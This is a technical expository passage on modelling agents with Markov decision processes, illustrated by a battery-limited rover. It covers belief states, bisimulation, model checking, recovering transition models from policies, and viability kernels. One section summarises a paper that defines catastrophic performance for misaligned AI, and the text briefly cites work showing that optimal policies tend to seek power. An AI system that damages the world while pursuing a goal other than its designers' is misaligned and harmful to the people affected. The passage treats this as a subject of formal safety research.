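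The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* observes that an agent can use only what it has remembered, whether in its own circuits or in notes left elsewhere. The agent therefore needs a summary that it can update at each step. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot, which cannot interpret the reply "yes" without knowing what came before. Instead of rereading the whole conversation, the chatbot keeps a record of details such as the user's intent and revises it after each message. The rover's charge is a summary of this kind, because the rover can update it at each step without consulting the rest of the log.

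Many earlier methods train such a summary to predict future observations. Kar and colleagues train the summary and the policy together to earn reward, and their method compared favourably with two predictive ones in five test environments. But a summary good enough for earning reward can still leave out facts about the agent's options. Suppose the rover earns 1 for every step at the dock. The policy "wait at the dock, and otherwise move in" is optimal and needs only the position, but the position does not show whether the rover can still get home. In a related general result, Hutter proves that a set of states can lack the Markov property and still yield an optimal policy, provided that the solution is the same, or nearly so, for all histories that share a state.

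### Beliefs about a hidden state

The standard rover always knows its charge. If its gauge were unreliable, the charge would still determine what could happen next, but the rover would not know it. Such a system is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It consists of an MDP, a set of observations, and a function O(o | s′, a) that gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner and may not know which floor it is on.

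The robot could act as if it were in the most likely place, but this ignores how uncertain it is, and a lost robot might do better to look for a landmark first. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore use a *belief*, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state s. (*Agents and Environments* uses "belief state" more broadly, for anything the agent remembers.) After action a and observation o, the new belief is

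b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ b(s) · p(s′ | s, a) / P(o | b, a).

The sum predicts the next state from the present belief. The factor in front gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the rover is at position 1 and assigns equal probability to charge 1 and charge 2. Its gauge is right 80% of the time and otherwise shows the other value. The gauge reads 2. Reading the gauge doesn't change the state, so the sum in the formula equals the old belief.

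| Charge | Old belief | Chance of reading 2 | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Waiting now strands the rover with probability 0.2, down from 0.5 before the reading. Moving in gets it home at either charge. A rover that stored only the most likely state would assume a charge of 2 and treat waiting as safe.

If the gauge's errors are independent, a second reading of 2 would raise the belief that the charge is 2 to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the gauge is stuck, the second reading adds no information, and the state must also include the gauge's condition.

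Not seeing something can also be evidence. In an example by Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot moves along a row of four squares. The goal is the third square, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot at the end of the row stays put if it tries to go further. The robot starts with equal belief that it is in each of the three non-goal squares. After it has tried to go east twice without seeing the goal, it assigns a probability of about 0.74 to being in the easternmost square.

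Beliefs have the Markov property even though observations do not. Given the present belief, knowing more about past actions and observations would not improve the prediction. Treating each belief as a state therefore gives an ordinary MDP. But there are infinitely many beliefs even when the agent is unsure between only two states, because the probability of the first can be any number from 0 to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues note that MDPs with a continuous set of states are very difficult to solve in general, although this one has some structure that helps.

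The belief is also only as good as the kernel, the error rates and the starting belief used to compute it. A modeller without probabilities can instead track the set of states the rover might be in, but that set is less informative here because a gauge that is sometimes wrong never rules out either charge.

Hidden states also complicate the list of admissible actions. A rover that might be in (1,1) or (1,0) doesn't know whether it can move in, so it may have a way home without knowing it. Kaelbling and colleagues avoid this problem by using one set of actions for all states. To do the same for the rover, the modeller would have to replace the dash under "in" at (1,0) with an attempt that leaves the rover where it is. If the rover tries to move in and fails, it learns that its battery is empty.

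### When two states can become one

A state can also contain more than it needs. *Bisimulation* is a test for whether a modeller can merge states without changing what can happen. The modeller sorts the states into blocks, and the sorting is a bisimulation if any two states in the same block

- agree on every fact that the modeller wants to keep track of,
- have the same admissible actions, and
- lead to the same blocks under each of those actions.

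The rover's two stranded states, (1,0) and (2,0), have no admissible actions, so they can be merged unless someone, such as a recovery team, needs to know the rover's position. The states at position 1 can't be merged in either case, because the rover has three actions at (1,1) and none at (1,0), and "wait" strands it from (1,1) but not from (1,2). Merging them would give the position-only model again, which fails for the same reason. Hutter notes that the Markov condition on φ is essentially a bisimulation condition applied to histories.

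One can find the best possible merger by starting with large blocks of states and splitting them. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted this method to MDPs and showed that the resulting smaller model can be used to solve the original. The rover has no facts to track except the admissible actions, so the first round groups states with the same actions. Each later round splits a block if the same action leads its members to different blocks.

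| Round | Blocks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {(0,0)}, {(0,1), (0,2), (0,3)}, {(1,0), (2,0)}, {(1,1), (1,2), (1,3)}, {(2,1), (2,2), (2,3)} | 5 |
| 2 | {(0,0)}, {(0,1)}, {(0,2), (0,3)}, {(1,0), (2,0)}, {(1,1)}, {(1,2), (1,3)}, {(2,1)}, {(2,2), (2,3)} | 8 |
| 3 | {(1,0), (2,0)}, and every other state by itself | 11 |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the two stranded states are the only ones that can merge. If the state also recorded whether the rover carried a rock sample, and the sample had no effect and was of no interest, the procedure would reduce the resulting 24 states to the same 11 blocks.

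Bisimulation is stricter than a comparison of possible action sequences. Suppose one vending machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while another takes a coin and then sometimes offers only tea and sometimes only coffee. "Coin, tea" and "coin, coffee" are possible on both machines, but only the first leaves the choice to the customer. Bisimulation distinguishes the machines because no state of the second has both drinks available. Castro's *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compares bisimulation with a test based on the probabilities of observation sequences, and shows that how the two relate depends on how much the agent can observe.

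With a transition kernel, two states s and t in the same block must have the same probability of moving to each block C under each action a:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(s′ | t, a), with both sums over all s′ in C.

Spork, Baier and colleagues point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) that this test is fragile, because the slightest change in one probability can separate two states that used to match. Modellers therefore often allow a small tolerance ε.

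A small tolerance can mislead in two ways. Near-equality doesn't carry over from one pair of states to the next. With ε = 0.01, Spork and colleagues can build a row of 101 states in which each is within the tolerance of its neighbour, but the first moves to a certain target with probability 0 and the last with probability 1. Errors also build up over time. For two states within ε of each other, the probabilities of any event that depends on the next k steps can differ by as much as

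1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.63 after 100.

*Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) uses the example of a padlock. One lock has 100,000 combinations, and an ideal lock cannot be opened by any guess. If a thief guesses at random, the chance of opening the lock on each guess differs by 0.00001 between the two. The real lock is still closed after 1,000 guesses with probability about 0.99, but it is open after 100,000 guesses with probability 0.63, and a thief who never stops will eventually open it with probability 1. Treating the locks as equal therefore causes only a small error over 1,000 guesses, but it gives the wrong answer to whether the real lock will stay closed for ever.

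Approximate merging is safer when the outcome is settled quickly. Spork and colleagues discuss a bound on the error in the probability of ever reaching a goal. If the modeller has marked every state from which the goal can't be reached, the error is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the system reaches the goal or a marked state. For example, if the wheels of the rover on sand at (1,2) grip with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9, ε is 0.01. The rover needs 1.1 steps on average at the higher probability, so the bound is 0.011. The actual risk of being stranded rises by 0.0021, from 0.01 to 0.0121.

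### Assumptions about time

A state can pass all these tests and still give wrong predictions if the model treats time too simply. The rover's table assumes that the world stays the same while the rover decides, that every step takes the same amount of time, and that the rules never change.

In driving, unlike in chess, the world keeps changing while the agent chooses an action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that take one time step to choose an action, while the previously chosen action is still taking effect. The state s is then no longer enough to predict the future, so they replace it with the pair (s, a), where a is the action already under way. For example, a rover at (1,2) can still get home if "in" is under way, but not if "out" is. Using these pairs gives the rover up to 12 × 4 = 48 states. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning via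 Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) describes how a model with a constant delay of Δ steps becomes an ordinary MDP whose states include the last Δ actions. With a delay of three steps, the rover could have 12 × 4³ = 768 states.

The assumption matters for language models that reason at length before they act. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play the video games Frogger and Snake. In their real-time versions, the game moves on after the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, or pieces of text, even if the model has not chosen an action. Doing nothing therefore becomes admissible in every state, and the agent may do it without choosing to.

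A model trained on games that wait for each move lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. A model trained under gradually increasing time pressure lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on a new kind. The second model also received new observations while it was still reasoning, so it did not have to act on an outdated state.

*Agents and Environments* notes that time points need not be evenly spaced, since a step can also end whenever something interesting happens. Unequal steps cause problems only if something depends on elapsed time, such as a deadline. The usual solution is a *semi-Markov decision process*, which also gives each transition a fixed or random duration. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) connects these models with "macro actions", sequences of smaller actions treated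 as one.

Recording durations adds no states if nothing of interest happens during a transition. If something might, the modeller can cut the transition into short, equal pieces. Suppose each of the rover's moves takes three minutes and everything else takes one. Cutting a move into one-minute pieces adds two states in which the rover is partway there. The table contains twelve moves, so the number of states rises from 12 to 36.

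**The rules stay the same.** Suppose the rover's battery wears, so that after a year the charger can fill it only to 2. The rover then arrives at position 1 with one unit of charge and can no longer wait there for a measurement, although nothing in the table has changed. The general fix is to include time in the state, replacing s with (t, s). *Reachable Space Characterization of Markov Decision Processes with Time Variability* (2019) lets both the admissible actions, A(s, t), and the transition probabilities depend on time. Each transition also specifies when the next state is reached, so the model can handle steps of unequal length.

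Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of repair in a grid world whose rules change over time. A standard learning algorithm failed to find the best route, but versions that accounted for time found it.

If the state includes a clock, the number of states grows in proportion to the period covered. A rover that takes one step an hour needs 12 × 8,760 = 105,120 states for a year. No state recurs, just as with full histories. If the modeller knows why the rules change, adding the cause to the state instead of a clock takes fewer states. Adding the battery's capacity, which is either 2 or 3, gives the rover at most 24 states, however long it operates.

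A clock also requires the modeller to know when changes will happen. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) deals with large changes that the agent does not expect. If the modeller knows that the charger might break but not when, the state can include whether it is working, and the rover can keep a belief about that. If nobody considered that the charger might break, the model will still include recharging after the real rover can no longer do it.

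## Policies and the behaviour they produce over time

A policy is a rule for choosing among the actions listed in the rover's table. It may use the whole history and choose at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines two simpler kinds. A *deterministic* policy puts all the probability on a single action, and a *memoryless* policy depends only on the present state.

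A policy that is both deterministic and memoryless is a list with one action for each state, so such policies are easy to count. The rover has two actions at (0,0) and three at each of the other dock states. With charge in the battery, it has three actions at position 1 and two at position 2. A stranded rover has nothing to choose. That makes

2 × 3³ × 3³ × 2³ = 11,664

deterministic memoryless policies. There are infinitely many random ones, because a probability can be any number from 0 to 1, and infinitely many that use the history.

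Some behaviour needs these larger classes of policies. Suppose the rover should wait at the dock for one step and then leave. No deterministic memoryless policy does this, because waiting at (0,3) leads back to (0,3), where the policy picks "wait" again. Under a random memoryless policy that leaves with probability 1/2 at each step, the rover will eventually leave, but the number of waits is random. A policy that uses the history can make it leave after exactly one wait.

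Randomness can also make up for missing information. In an example by Cifuentes, an agent has to take one action in the first state and a different action in the second, but the two states look the same. A deterministic policy that depends only on the present observation picks the same action in both and never reaches the goal. A policy that picks actions at random reaches it with probability 1. An agent with a memory could also reach it by alternating between the two actions.

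### A system that runs by itself

Once the policy is fixed, there are no choices left to make. If a memoryless policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chance of moving from s to s′ is

q(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a).

When a policy chooses actions using only the current state, the policy and the transitions together form a *Markov chain*, a system that moves from state to state without any input. A policy that uses the history also produces a Markov chain, as long as the state includes the part of the history that the policy uses.

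Under a deterministic memoryless policy, each of the rover's states has at most one successor. There are twelve states, so the rover must eventually either get stranded or revisit a state and repeat the same cycle from then on. Starting from (0,3), the 11,664 policies produce only ten different state sequences.

| States from (0,3) onwards | Policies | Stranded? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,3) for ever | 7,776 | no |
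| (0,3), (1,2), (0,1), then (0,1) for ever | 432 | no |
| (0,3), (1,2), (0,1), repeated | 432 | no |
| (0,3), (1,2), (1,1), (0,0), then (0,0) for ever | 216 | no |
| (0,3), (1,2), (1,1), (0,0), repeated | 216 | no |
| (0,3), (1,2), (0,1), (1,0) | 432 | yes |
| (0,3), (1,2), (1,1), (1,0) | 432 | yes |
| (0,3), (1,2), (1,1), (2,0) | 432 | yes |
| (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (1,0) | 648 | yes |
| (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (2,0) | 648 | yes |

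There are so few sequences because most policies differ only in states the rover never visits. The number of policies that produce a sequence is a poor guide to how likely the sequence is, partly because "wait" and "charge" count as two choices at (0,3).

### Counting visits

One way to summarise a policy's behaviour is to record how much time the system spends in each state, giving earlier visits more weight. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the *visit distribution* for this. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ, so state x gets the total

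f(x) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = x), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If the rover repeats the short trip (0,3), (1,2), (0,1), it is at (0,3) on steps 0, 3, 6 and so on, which gives the discounted sum 1 + γ³ + γ⁶ + … = 1/(1 − γ³).

| State | Steps | f | f at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3) | 0, 3, 6, … | 1/(1 − γ³) | 3.69 |
| (1,2) | 1, 4, 7, … | γ/(1 − γ³) | 3.32 |
| (0,1) | 2, 5, 8, … | γ²/(1 − γ³) | 2.99 |

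The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so dividing by 10 turns them into proportions.

The *value* of a policy is the expected total of its discounted rewards. If the reward R depends only on the state, one can group the total by state instead of by time, which gives

V = Σₓ f(x) · R(x).

Value is therefore linear in f. A reward of 1 for each step at position 1 gives the short-trip rover a value of 3.32. Adding a reward of 0.5 for each step at (0,1) raises the value by half of 2.99, to about 4.82. Someone who has computed f once can calculate the policy's value under any reward on states without simulating it again. Turner and colleagues also use visit distributions to define POWER, a measure of an agent's options.

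Linearity limits what such rewards can encourage. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay in either of two states or alternate between them. No reward function makes alternating the only best policy. If one state earns more, staying there is better, and if both earn the same, staying in either is just as good.

The visit distribution also doesn't record which visits belong to the same trajectory. Suppose one rover tosses a coin once, at the start, then repeats the short trip forever on heads or stays at the dock forever on tails. A second rover tosses a coin every three steps to decide whether to make one short trip or stay at the dock for those three steps. At every step, both rovers have the same chance of being in each state, so they have the same visit distribution at every discount rate and the same value under any reward on states. But the first rover has an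 even chance of never leaving the dock, while the second eventually leaves with probability 1.

### When performance counts as catastrophic

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also use expected value to try to define catastrophe. They point out that theorems about misaligned AI usually compare an agent with the best possible one. Such theorems can't distinguish an agent that is merely less useful than it could be from one that ruins everything. Comparing the agent with the worst possible one isn't much better, because the usual worry is an AI system that does damage while pursuing another goal, not one that sets out to do harm.

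Their definition starts from the return of a trajectory, which is

Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward function that represents the designer's preferences. It then compares the agent's expected return V with two reference values:

- The *baseline value* V₀ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. To compute it, Marklund and colleagues add a separate transition matrix for a world without the agent.
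- The *orthogonal value* V₁ is the expected return of a random trajectory that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, the trajectory is independent of r, and its distribution is the one with the shortest computer program.

For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ η · V₁ + (1 − η) · V₀.

A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, so its performance counts as catastrophic only if η is tiny. At η = 1, catastrophic performance means the agent has undone everything that made the world better than a random one.

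In the worked example, the state is a cell on a 48 × 48 grid, with the best and worst cells placed at random. The state starts fairly near the best cell because people have already improved it, and without the agent it tends to move closer. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic at 3.9 or below.

A second example, set in the building game Minecraft, tests whether the drop's name is accurate. A program of twelve symbols can describe a world of random blocks, but presumably not a city that anyone would want. The orthogonal value is then roughly the value of having no city. Marklund and colleagues call this argument informal and accept that one could contrive a programming language in which the ideal city has a very short description.

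Because the definition uses expected return, it can miss rare disasters. An agent that brings a large benefit 99 times out of 100 and destroys everything the other time can have an expected return above the baseline, in which case its performance is not catastrophic under the definition for any η. Ruling out such an agent requires a condition on individual trajectories.

### Properties of whole trajectories

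Computer scientists write such conditions in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), in which every formula is either true or false of a given trajectory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, list its main operators, which can express the following conditions on the rover:

- *Next*: the rover is at position 1 after the coming step.
- *Eventually*: the rover reaches position 1 at some point.
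- *Always*: the rover is at the dock or has charge, so it is never stranded.
- *Until*: the rover stays at the dock until its battery is full.

"Never stranded" is a *safety* property. If a trajectory violates it, it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo the violation. The mutual exclusion that Keller proved for parallel programs is another safety property. "Eventually reaches position 1" is a *liveness* property. However long the rover has waited at the dock, it might still leave, so no finite record can refute the property.

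A system can be safe by doing nothing, so designers usually want properties of both kinds. Five of the rover's ten sequences satisfy "never stranded", including the one where it stays at the dock for ever. Only the two repeated trips also satisfy "always eventually at position 1", meaning that the rover keeps going back there.

A *model checker* is a program that tests whether every trajectory a model allows has a given property. For a safety property, it starts from the initial state and collects the states that could come next, then the states after those, until it finds a bad state or there are no new states to collect. If the rover may take any admissible action, the checker finds a stranded state after three steps and returns a path to it, such as (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (1,0), as a counterexample.

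To test a liveness property, the checker looks for loops. In a finite model, a trajectory that avoids position 1 for ever must visit some state twice, so the checker only needs to search for a loop that avoids position 1. Waiting at (0,3) is such a loop. For more complicated formulas, the checker builds a small automaton that reads the trajectory and recognises violations. It runs the automaton alongside the model and searches the combination for a violating loop. If there is none, the property holds for all of the model's trajectories, even if there are infinitely many.

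The result is a proof about the model, so it doesn't cover a real rover whose battery has worn.

Some properties require the agent to remember something. Suppose the rover should make one trip and then stay at the dock with a full battery for ever. A deterministic memoryless policy either leaves that state, (0,3), every time or never leaves it. A random memoryless policy doesn't help, because if there is any chance of leaving, the rover will eventually leave again with probability 1.

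The solution is to add one bit to the state. The bit starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the rover first reaches position 1, which doubles the number of states from 12 to 24. The rover can now leave (0,3) if the bit is 0 and wait there if it is 1, and this policy is memoryless on the enlarged states. The original 12 states already had the Markov property, so the bit doesn't improve predictions of what can happen next. It is needed only because the task depends on the past. The automaton inside a model checker works in the same way, recording how much of the property the trajectory has satisfied so far.

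### Actions that last several steps

A *temporally extended action* treats a piece of a policy as a single action. The modeller specifies the states in which it can begin, the policy to follow while it runs, and the condition that ends it. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning call such an action an "option", a much narrower meaning than the word has in everyday use.

The rover could have two of them, both beginning and ending at (0,3). The short trip, "out, in, charge", takes three steps, and the long trip, "out, wait, in, charge", takes four. Because the durations differ, this is a semi-Markov model, and the value of what follows is multiplied by γ³ after a short trip and γ⁴ after a long one. If the rover earns 1 for each step at position 1 and γ is 0.9, repeating the short trip indefinitely has a value of 3.32, compared with 4.97 for the long trip.

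An extended action can also have uncertain results. For "keep moving in until home or stranded" on the sand, the modeller can leave out the individual attempts and enter in a kernel the overall chances from (1,2), which are 0.99 for home and 0.01 for stranded.

Extended actions shorten plans, because 100 short trips take 100 decisions instead of 300. They also allow a policy to use memory without representing it explicitly. If the rover picks a trip at random each time it is at (0,3), its policy is memoryless over trips but not over single steps, because its action at (1,2) depends on which trip it is on.

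But extended actions don't let the rover do anything new, since every trajectory made of trips was possible before. They can also hide possibilities. If the only actions are "wait", "short trip" and "long trip", the rover's model shrinks to the single state (0,3). A model checker would then report that the rover can never get stranded, because the modeller has removed the actions that strand it. The smaller model also leaves out the option of switching from a short trip to a long one at (1,2).

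### Recovering the transitions from a policy

Transitions and a policy together determine behaviour. Richens and colleagues ask whether one can recover the transitions from the policy alone. Their theorem is about agents that accept many different goals, so the policy takes both a goal and a history as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also join several sequences with "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

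The theorem has the following assumptions:

- The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, which also excludes environments that react to the policy itself.
- The agent can get from every state to every other.
- The agent observes the state and follows a deterministic policy.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its *failure rate*.

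The rover breaks the second assumption, because no transition leads out of (1,0) or (2,0) and none leads into (1,3) or (2,3). If a rescue team takes stranded rovers back to the dock and charges them, and the modeller removes the four states that cannot be reached from (0,3), the theorem applies to the rover on sand.

An outsider wants to know the probability p that the wheels grip when the rover moves in from (1,1). The outsider gives the rover, at (0,3), a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

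- pick "wait" first, then try to move in from (1,1) ten times and succeed at most k times, or
- pick "charge" first, then make the same ten attempts and succeed more than k times.

At (0,3) both labels leave the rover where it is, so the first action only shows which way the rover has chosen. The rover can always return to (1,1) and try again, so the result depends only on how often the wheels grip. If X is the number of successes in ten attempts, the best possible chance is P(X ≤ k) for the first way and P(X > k) for the second. With p = 0.9, the chances are as follows.

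| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | charge |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | charge |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | wait |

The outsider raises k from 0 and notes where the answer changes from "charge" to "wait". A perfect agent changes at k = 9, which gives the estimate 9/10 = 0.9. The rover never has to drive, because the outsider only asks for its first action under each goal. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 would also change at k = 9, because the worse choice would put it over that rate at any k in this example.

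In general, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so ten attempts correspond to a depth of n = 21. For a perfect agent and p = 0.9, the error is at most 0.095. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take 900 attempts. Repeating the procedure for every transition recovers the whole kernel.

The bound is weak for rare events. If an event has probability 0.001, the bound after ten attempts allows an error of about 0.01, ten times the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the assumptions even if its policy doesn't reflect a rare failure.

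Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy, yet the recovered probabilities were close to the true ones on average. With goals of depth 600, the mean error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. Because these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from a policy, but not that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

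The theorem covers both kinds of agent. It proves that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's policy to within the stated error. Richens and colleagues say that it does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan.

### Agents the theorem does not cover

The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could recover the probabilities from their policies. If all actions had the same effects, any policy would be optimal for next-step goals, whatever the probabilities were. Someone who sees only the policy therefore can't rule out such a world.

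An agent with a single goal reveals little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that an optimal deterministic policy for one discounted reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With twelve states and four actions available in each, that is 24 bits, although such an environment has 12 × 4 × 11 = 528 independent transition probabilities. The outsider's method also requires an agent that accepts goals as input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own trajectory, so any knowledge they have of the environment must be in their memory.

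Cifuentes extends the theorem to random policies with a failure rate below 1/2. An agent with a failure rate of 1/2 could toss a fair coin at every k, and its answers would then contain no information about p.

Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see the full state, if the goals refer to the true states. The result is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because the best policy for these goals moves at random after its first action. There is no deadline, so random movement eventually produces all the required attempts, and the agent may achieve its goal without knowing it. A penalty for slowness might make the result false. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses tests on observations instead and finds that good performance no longer reveals the kernel, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. Good performance still requires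 the agent's memory to distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions.

The demand for competence at every goal is the hardest to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any failure rate below 1, a deterministic memoryless policy that is not optimal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. An agent that does 1% worse than the best at each of 100 sub-goals completes them all only about 37% as often, because the shortfalls multiply. The error bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks towards zero with increasing depth only if the failure rate stays below some fixed number less than 1, and the failure rate of these imperfect agents does not.

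Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time and certify those on which the agent does well. They prove a tighter bound for certified transitions. In their example, it is 0.67% at depth 100, compared with 5.31% from the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when its task involved a pen and paper on uncertified transitions. However, certification requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so testers can check an agent's knowledge only of transitions for which they already have one.

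Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't replace this outside check. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false set of transition probabilities under which the same policy does well on all of them. An outsider who assumes the agent is competent would then infer these false probabilities instead of the true ones.

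## What an agent can reach and what it can avoid for ever

A policy picks out one way for the rover to behave, while the transition table determines what it could do under every policy. The *reachable set* of a starting state contains every state that some sequence of admissible actions can lead to. The *viability kernel* of a chosen safe set contains every state from which some policy can keep the rover inside that set for ever. If the table is finite, a short algorithm can compute either one exactly.

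### The reachable set

The algorithm is the search that a model checker uses for safety properties, except that it always continues until there are no new states. It starts with a set R₀ that contains only the starting state, and each round computes

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {s′ : some action in some state of Rₖ leads to s′}.

From (0,3), the rover's set grows as follows.

| Round | New states | Total |
|---|---|---|
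| 0 | (0,3) | 1 |
| 1 | (1,2) | 2 |
| 2 | (0,1), (1,1), (2,1) | 5 |
| 3 | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | 8 |
| 4 | none | 8 |

The round in which a state first appears is the smallest number of steps the rover needs to reach it. Four states never appear: (0,2), (1,3), (2,2) and (2,3). The charger always fills the battery to 3, and the trip to position 1 uses one unit, so a rover from the dock cannot reach position 1 with a full battery. The table includes these four states only because it lists every pair of position and charge.

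Each entry in the reachable set is a separate possibility. The rover can reach (2,1), and it can reach (0,0), but it cannot reach (0,0) after (2,1).

### The viability kernel

For the goal "never stranded", the safe set K₀ contains the ten states other than (1,0) and (2,0). The algorithm now removes states instead of adding them. A state stays only if the rover has an action there that keeps it inside the current set:

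Kᵢ₊₁ = {s in Kᵢ : some action in A(s) leads to a state in Kᵢ}.

The first round removes (2,1), where both actions strand the rover. The second round removes nothing, so the kernel has nine states. The rover at (2,1) still has charge and has not failed, but no policy can save it. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes this situation in general terms, as a state in which a system can avoid failing immediately but will still fail within a finite time.

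The algorithm in that paper removes state-action pairs as well as states, which makes the result more useful. Of the rover's 26 pairs, five lead straight to a stranded state and two more lead to (2,1). The remaining 19 form the least restrictive safe rule. A rover that starts in the kernel and uses only these 19 pairs never gets stranded, while using any of the seven removed pairs makes stranding certain.

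*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) computes viability kernels alongside empowerment, a measure of how many outcomes an agent can choose between. It includes a proof, in the proof checker Lean, that the algorithm does not remove too many states. The proof covers any operation on sets of states that only removes states and never gives a smaller result for a larger set. Applying such an operation repeatedly to the full set eventually changes nothing, and the set that remains contains every other set that the operation leaves unchanged.

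In the rover's case, the sets left unchanged are those in which every state has an action that keeps the rover in the set. Control theorists call such a set *controlled invariant*. Keller's proofs about parallel programs needed every transition to preserve a property, whereas here one action per state is enough. The four dock states form a controlled invariant set, because the rover can wait there. The kernel is the largest controlled invariant set within the safe set, and *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) gives "maximal controlled-invariant set" as another name for it.

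When calculating the full viability kernel would take too much computation, it can still be bounded from inside and outside. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out that any controlled invariant set lies inside the kernel, while stopping the algorithm early gives a set that contains the kernel.

Only five of the eight states the rover can reach from (0,3) are in the kernel: (0,0), (0,1), (0,3), (1,1) and (1,2). None of them is at position 2. The rover can either reach position 2 or avoid ever being stranded, but not both. A designer who checked the two abilities separately would miss this conflict. With a fourth unit of charge, the rover could go to position 2 and get home with an empty battery.

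### Disturbances

Suppose that in cold weather every action that normally uses one unit of charge uses two with probability 0.1, although the charge never falls below 0 and moves still succeed. A cautious designer may want a guarantee that holds for every possible outcome. The *worst-case kernel* contains a state only if the rover has an action there whose possible results are all in the kernel too.

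The first round now removes (2,2) as well as (2,1), because moving in from (2,2) leads to (1,1) or (1,0). The second round removes nothing, so eight states remain. The rover is still safe at (2,3), because moving in leads to (1,2) or (1,1), and it can get home from either. Only 14 of the 26 state-action pairs are now safe. The long trip is no longer safe because it includes a wait at (1,2), but the short trip still is.

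The worst-case kernel treats (2,1) and (2,2) alike, although the rover's prospects in them are very different. To see this, let W(s) be the best chance of staying safe for ever from s. Start with W₀ = 1 in the safe states and 0 in the stranded ones, and repeat

Wₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Wₖ(s′), summed over s′,

for the safe states, leaving the stranded ones at 0. The result is 0 at (2,1) but 0.9 at (2,2), because the rover gets home unless the first move costs two units. It is 1 at all eight states of the worst-case kernel and nowhere else. This is no accident. A trajectory that ends in a stranded state gets there in finitely many steps, so in a finite model it has a positive probability, and a policy that allows one cannot be safe with probability 1. Reaching a goal is different, as the computer that may fail to shut down showed: it shuts down with probability 1, although in the worst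 case it never does.

A small risk on each trip adds up over many trips. Suppose the rover repeats the long trip and skips the wait if it arrives at position 1 with only one unit. It gets stranded if the move out uses one unit and the wait uses two, which happens on each trip with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It survives ten trips with probability 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

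### What the agent knows when it acts

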